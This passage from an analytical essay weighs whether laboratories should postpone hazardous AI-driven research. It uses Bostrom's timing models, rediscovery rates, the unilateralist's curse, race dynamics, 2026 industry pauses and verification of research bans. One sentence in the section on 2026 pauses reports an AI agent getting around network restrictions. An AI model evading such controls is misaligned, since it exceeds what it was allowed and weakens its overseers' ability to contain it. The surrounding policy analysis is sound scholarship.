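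He finds that a fixed launch date is no longer the best plan when developers can test the system during the pause. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. This supports ending a deferral when a condition is met, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Some people gain more from speed than others. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Similarly, a patient with the disease has a strong reason to want the biological search done now, while a healthy twenty-year-old would face the same hazard for much less benefit.

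### What counts as the danger of waiting

Binder's earlier model, which Bostrom cites, makes it easier to see why his delays are so short. It considers only whether humanity survives. Each year without superintelligence carries a background hazard, h, that something else will drive humanity extinct, and a successful deployment would end that hazard. Deployment carries its own risk, which safety work reduces. If S(t) is the chance that humanity survives a deployment at time t, the best time to deploy is when

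S′(t) / S(t) = h

People should stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose a year of work reduces the deployment risk from 10 to 9 per cent. The chance of surviving deployment rises from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 per cent. The year of waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard for that year is less than 1.1 per cent.

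If the deployment risk falls at a steady proportional rate k, the rule is to deploy when the risk falls to h / (h + k). Binder uses a background hazard (h) of 0.1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent yearly fall in deployment risk (k), which give a threshold of about 1 per cent. Raising h to 2.5 per cent, the yearly death rate in Bostrom's model, gives a threshold of about 20 per cent, close to the 18.6 per cent he calculates. Most of the difference between the two results therefore arises because Binder counts human extinction as the danger of waiting, while Bostrom counts the death of each person now alive.

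Binder's rule implies that a government that mainly fears for its own survival will deploy AI at a higher risk than is good for humanity, because the government faces a higher background hazard than humanity does. Publishing a new safety technique could then make the world less safe, if it reduces the risk enough for such a government to deploy but not enough for deployment to be good for humanity.

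### Postponing one class of tasks

Bostrom's delays do not apply directly to the imaginary laboratory, because its decision does not determine when everyone gets a chance to live for 1,400 years. If it postpones the biological search, it can still rewrite its code, and other AI systems can still help doctors read scans, prove theorems and look for drugs by less hazardous methods. Most of the benefits of AI still arrive, so deferral gives up far less than a general pause does.

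Medicine is the difficult case because it is among the largest benefits of AI and also close to the main hazard. Longer and healthier lives account for most of the gain in Bostrom's calculation, so postponing all biology research might lead to a great many preventable deaths.

Postponing harmless tasks by mistake can therefore hurt people too. In the earlier screening example, the first check flagged about 50 harmless tasks along with 9 hazardous ones. If the harmless tasks were drug searches, the laboratory would postpone more than five useful searches for every dangerous one, and patients would wait for them without being any safer.

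People who want a slower approach to superintelligence also have a reason to protect medical research. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a 50 per cent initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine first reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy young adult. People who expect to live longer can wait longer. A society that postponed too much medicine might become more eager to take much larger risks.

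### When future generations count

The balance changes completely if people who might live in the future count as much as people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even on his most cautious assumptions, the potential for more than ten trillion human lives is lost for each second that settlement is delayed.

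Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. On this view, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one per cent of even one billion years is 10 million years.

At that rate, a three-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by just 0.0000003 percentage points. Nobody could measure such a small change, or even be sure that the delay would not increase the risk. If the postponed research would have made extinction slightly less likely, the same argument would favour doing it at once.

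The argument is also about permanent losses. A stolen method that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover, and future generations would still exist. The 10-million-year figure therefore doesn't apply to most hazardous findings, but it is relevant to something like mirror bacteria, which might threaten human survival.

The two papers are consistent because the conclusion depends on whose interests count. In 2003 Bostrom already wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasize speed, since people alive now have to survive long enough to benefit.

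Critics of the 2026 paper have mainly attacked its standpoint. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out people's concern for future generations. He thinks most people alive today would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The consent objection supports deferral much less than the others do, because the patients have not agreed to wait either.

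In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view. Commenters pointed out that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a world in which a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. One complained that the paper treats other ways of extending life as a side issue, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay. The paper says its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but Häggström fears policymakers will read it as advice.

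### Counting lives

Suppose the imaginary laboratory's search would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and the staff postpone it for three years. The delay costs 300,000 lives. If the catastrophe they fear would kill all 8 billion people, the delay breaks even when it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by

300,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00375 per cent

or about 0.004 percentage points. This is roughly 1 chance in 27,000, so deferral looks easy to justify.

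But if the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the delay has to reduce its chance by 3 percentage points. In the earlier timing example, waiting three years reduces the lifetime standing hazard from about 2.2 to 1.1 per cent. That saves about 108,000 lives on average, far fewer than the 300,000 lost, so the laboratory should run the search now. If the search has only a one in five chance of leading to the treatment, waiting loses 60,000 lives on average, and the laboratory should wait.

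This calculation leaves out several things:

- It counts every death equally. A treatment for very old patients might give each of them a few more years, while a catastrophe would also kill children.
- It ignores people who survive with serious illness or injury, as well as the economic damage from a catastrophe.
- It gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out.
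- It assumes that nobody finds another treatment for the same disease during the three years. If somebody does, fewer patients die because of the delay.
- It treats a life lost to the delay as fully compensated by a life saved from misuse, although the people who bear the cost and those who benefit may be different.
- It leaves out lost practice and the backlog, which depend on how many other tasks are waiting.
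- It assumes that no other laboratory makes the discovery first.

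## When other developers do not wait

If the imaginary laboratory postpones its biological search for five years, a rival may independently find the same mechanism in the second year. The standing hazard begins with this *rediscovery*, and the laboratory's restraint no longer delays it.

### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Suppose that others find the mechanism at a constant rate r of 0.5 a year. The chance that nobody else has found it after t years is e^(−rt), which is about 61 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after five. Adding up these chances over a deferral of T years gives the average exposure that the laboratory avoids:

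∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A five-year deferral avoids only about 1.8 years of exposure, and a ten-year deferral avoids about 2.0. However long the laboratory waits, it can't avoid more than 1/r years, which here is two.

Rediscovery can also reduce the harm done by the delay. If the rival publishes, patients get the new treatment then, so they too lose about 1.8 years instead of 5. The comparison between hazard and benefit is then much the same as it would be without rivals, though both are smaller.

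A rival who keeps the finding secret is worse than one who publishes it, because the hazard begins but patients get no benefit. The laboratory also keeps waiting, because it doesn't know about the discovery. In the earlier timing example, with a constant misalignment risk, the best delay for the search was about four years. If rivals secretly find the mechanism at a rate of 0.5 a year, and it is as dangerous in their hands as in anyone else's, the best delay falls to about 1.3 years. By then there is nearly an even chance that a rival has already found it.

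### How often people find the same thing

Science has many famous cases of rediscovery. For example, Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in 1922 and that Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early 19th century.

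Such lists can't give a rate, because nobody compiles the discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed attempts to estimate the rate and concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big and less common for the rest. According to (Roughly) Daily, his tentative figures are 2 to 3 per cent for simultaneous scientific discoveries and perhaps an 8 per cent chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within a decade. A mechanism behind a common disease would be one of the big ideas, so the laboratory should expect more competition than these averages imply.

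In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless research effectively stops. Deferral is compatible with this conjecture because it only needs to delay a capability long enough for defences to improve, and capabilities can take a long time to arrive. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but most of it was not built until 1991, although engineers of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough.

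The best measurements concern software flaws, because companies keep dated records of who reported what. Two studies from 2017 reached different answers.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 flaws that a private research group had found and turned into working attacks over 14 years. The median share of such a stockpile that other people discovered and disclosed was 5.76 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40 per cent.

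*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. In an earlier version of the paper, the rates for the two browsers were about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automatic testing system had reported some flaws to the database more than once.

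Much of the gap arises because the two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws already known to one skilled group, which chose them for their usefulness in attacks. They suggest that such groups look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from people who report flaws publicly. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, whatever their skill, and many of these may have been easier to find. They also note that only about 127 of the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study had accurate dates.

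Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could observe second reports only until the software's maker published a patch, since few people report a flaw that everyone knows about. Even before that, records are incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had been in the code for three years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records. Ablon and Bogart could not count rediscoveries by intelligence services that kept quiet, and these are the kind of rival the laboratory has most reason to fear.

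The table converts these estimates into constant yearly rates and shows what a five-year deferral would achieve at each.

| What the rate describes | Chance of rediscovery in the first year | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions in general | 0.8% | 4.9 years |
| Flaws in a private stockpile | 5.8% | 4.3 years |
| Serious flaws in four products | 12.7% | 3.6 years |
| Serious flaws in Android | 21.9% | 2.9 years |
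| The invented rate of 0.5 a year | 39% | 1.8 years |

By these standards, the rate of 0.5 a year is pessimistic. Real rates also vary. In the RAND study, about a quarter of the attacks lasted less than a year and a half before the flaws they used became known, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A laboratory usually can't tell in advance whether its finding would become known quickly or slowly.

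### What AI may change

All these estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. If attackers and defenders once found different flaws because they used different techniques, they may find more of the same ones when they all use the same few AI models. Herr and colleagues already counted finds made with shared tools, arguing that malicious parties are more likely to use a widely available tool. The reported overlap between the flaws found by Claude Mythos and by other leading models also suggests that duplicate finds may become more common.

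The imaginary laboratory's search is open-ended, however, whereas everyone who examines a program sees the same code. *Are technologies inevitable?* makes a case that the range of possible technologies is enormous, because existing ones can be combined in so many ways, and that people explore it somewhat haphazardly. It also gives reasons not to take this argument too far. Two laboratories that use the same model with different data and questions may find different mechanisms. They are much more likely to find the same one if both ask about a well-known disease and use the same public data.

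AI also reduces the resources a search requires, so more people can run one. Suppose the rate of rediscovery starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year as models improve. A five-year deferral then avoids about 2.5 years of exposure, most of it in the first three years, compared with 3.9 if the rate stayed at 0.1.

One rough guide to how long a single company's restraint can last is the gap between closed models, which their developers control, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If a search needs only the abilities of today's best closed model, outsiders may be able to run it without the developer's safeguards by next spring.

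But a general score is a poor predictor of when someone will make a particular discovery, because it averages over many abilities. An open model can trail by much more than four months in biology, especially if its developers left dangerous data out of its training. The search may also need unpublished measurements or a laboratory to test its results. Most importantly, somebody has to think of the question. If rivals gain the ability after four months and then find the mechanism at a rate of 0.5 per year, a five-year deferral avoids about 2.1 years of exposure.

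The gap can also overstate the protection. Another company's closed model may reach the same ability within weeks.

### The most optimistic laboratory decides

A rival can undo a deferral without being reckless. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone. The parties judge the action's value separately and make different mistakes. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic party's judgment.

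Suppose a search would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and each laboratory's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the search is worthwhile. If five laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. This happens even though no laboratory is malicious or worse at judging than the others. Similarly, one team's decision to publish was enough to defeat Szilard's plea for secrecy in 1939.

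The unilateralist's curse applies twice to hazardous knowledge. One optimistic laboratory is enough to produce the finding, and if several laboratories then keep it secret, one optimist among them is enough to publish it. Neither step can easily be undone, so the cautious majority has little chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

A majority vote among the five laboratories would reduce the chance of running the harmful search from 58 to about 3 per cent. Giving each laboratory a veto would reduce it further, but the most pessimistic laboratory would then decide for everyone. If the search were beneficial, with a true value of +1, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one laboratory wrongly blocked it.

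Laboratories can apply some of this reasoning without holding a vote. A laboratory about to run a search that several capable rivals considered and declined should suspect that it has underestimated the danger. This inference works only if the laboratory knows why its rivals declined, since they may have found the search expensive or dull. It is also weaker if every laboratory asked the same AI model to assess the hazard, because their agreement would then be little more than one opinion.

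### Whether restraint helps the careless

Opponents of unilateral restraint argue that a careful developer who abstains lets a less careful one take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Its proponents expect the first country with AGI to be able to dominate the others, and fear that an authoritarian state will get there first. They add that racing would bring the great benefits of AGI sooner, and that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to align them.

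On this view, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is dangerous even for the likely winner. It leaves less time to make systems safe, and a country that expects to be dominated might start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. They recommend cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

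Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that if the American government led a race to develop AI, it would have to keep its lead, keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, avoid war and keep control of its own systems, all at once. They conclude that such a race would be unacceptably dangerous and favour building the means for an international halt, though they concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

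There is some direct evidence that competition makes researchers less careful. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes work by Hill and Stein on biologists who determine the shapes of proteins. In the most competitive races, scientists deposited their results two months faster than for lower-priority proteins, and their work was significantly lower in quality. They also overestimated the penalty for losing, expecting a beaten project to get 59 per cent fewer citations when the real drop was just over a third of that. A poorly determined protein structure is far less serious than a leaked pathogen design, but the pressure to skip checks is similar.

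The prisoner's dilemma fits a hazardous search less well than it fits AGI. A company that finds a dangerous mechanism first gets the patent, but its staff and their families are exposed to the hazard like everyone else. Suppose this lowers the payoff for searching alone from 4 to 2.5. A company then does best to wait if its rival waits, though it still does best to search if its rival searches. With these numbers, it should wait if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will too. The exact figure means little, but reliable information about rivals can now change the decision, which it could not do in the original dilemma.

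A careful laboratory might still want to be first to prepare a defence. This is a good reason when the finding reveals a flaw that a software company can patch in weeks. A head start of a few months would probably be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against the biological mechanism. The laboratory would also have created another copy for someone to steal, perhaps years before the rival found the mechanism.

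### Pauses and pacing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that work deliberately. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies.

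Their own version, written for IFP, is the closest of these proposals to deferral. They would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If that research crossed a set threshold, governments would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work, stronger public defences or useful applications. AI development overall could still go faster than it does today. They also want to avoid rules that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

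The AI Futures Project asked for much more. Its July proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six writers, said that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This transparency would help outsiders check an agreement on training, but it would defeat its purpose for hazardous findings by disclosing them, unless the companies made an exception for them.

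The actual pauses were shorter and self-imposed. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped further work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got around network restrictions on the 20th. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

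Competitors did not all stop at the same time. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg had implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although ETV Bharat reported that he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

Company leaders agreed more readily on inspection than on delay. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors in November. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally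 unenforceable, and those terms do not require anyone to postpone research.

The year's events show that a company will stop valuable work for a few weeks when its own systems have visibly failed. They are weak evidence about whether rivals would jointly give up a promising search for years because of a harm that nobody has seen. They also concern training or deployment as a whole, rather than particular kinds of research. A company can pause the training of its next model and still use the current one to look for biological mechanisms. OpenAI's September pause came closer to a restriction on research because, as worded, it also covered tool use by its most capable models, and an automated search would probably need tool use.

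An agreement to wait could help even if some developers refuse. Suppose five rivals each have a 0.1 yearly rate of finding the mechanism, for the combined rate of 0.5. If three of them agree to wait as well, the rate falls to 0.2, and a five-year deferral avoids about 3.2 years of exposure instead of 1.8. If the two that refuse are the most likely to succeed, the agreement avoids much less exposure.

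### Checking a rule on research tasks

Large training runs are relatively easy to notice because they need many thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, but rivals can't yet reliably verify what those chips are doing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe several possible methods, such as chips that securely report on the code they run, spot checks on computations, and power meters that reveal what type of work a data centre is doing. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are working on them.

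A rule on research tasks would be harder to check by these methods. The biological search might take a week on a model that also answers millions of ordinary questions, and its electricity use would look like any other. An inspector would have to read what the staff asked and what the system found. The laboratory would object to exposing its drug research, and if the search had succeeded, the inspector would learn the dangerous mechanism. Fist and colleagues mention that both sides might let an AI system they trust inspect sensitive records and report only whether anyone had broken the agreement. Such a system would be especially useful here, but it would have to recognize a hazardous search that someone had deliberately mislabeled.

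Sandberg's survey of past bans gives further reason for doubt. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce the rule. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small facilities and have strong reasons to do so. The American government's attempt to restrict advanced encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy, and a restriction on searches run on downloaded models would have the same weakness.

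A company has less to gain by cheating on a narrow rule than on a general pause, because it can postpone a few kinds of search and still train and sell models. Sandberg observes that bans restrain research more easily than the use of a technology, because most researchers work openly and depend on funding and reputation. Developers of closed models can watch for forbidden searches in their own logs, and outside evaluators could check that they do. None of these checks would restrain someone who runs an open model in private.

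Compliance with the rule would be easiest to check when a search requires laboratory experiments. Testing a mechanism takes cells, equipment and often made-to-order DNA, and suppliers can notice unusual purchases. Mirror bacteria meet most of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban, since building one would take years of specialized work and hardly anyone now wants to. A purely computational search for drug targets meets almost none of those conditions. If inspectors can't tell such a search from ordinary drug research, governments may have to choose between trusting the laboratories and restricting the whole field.
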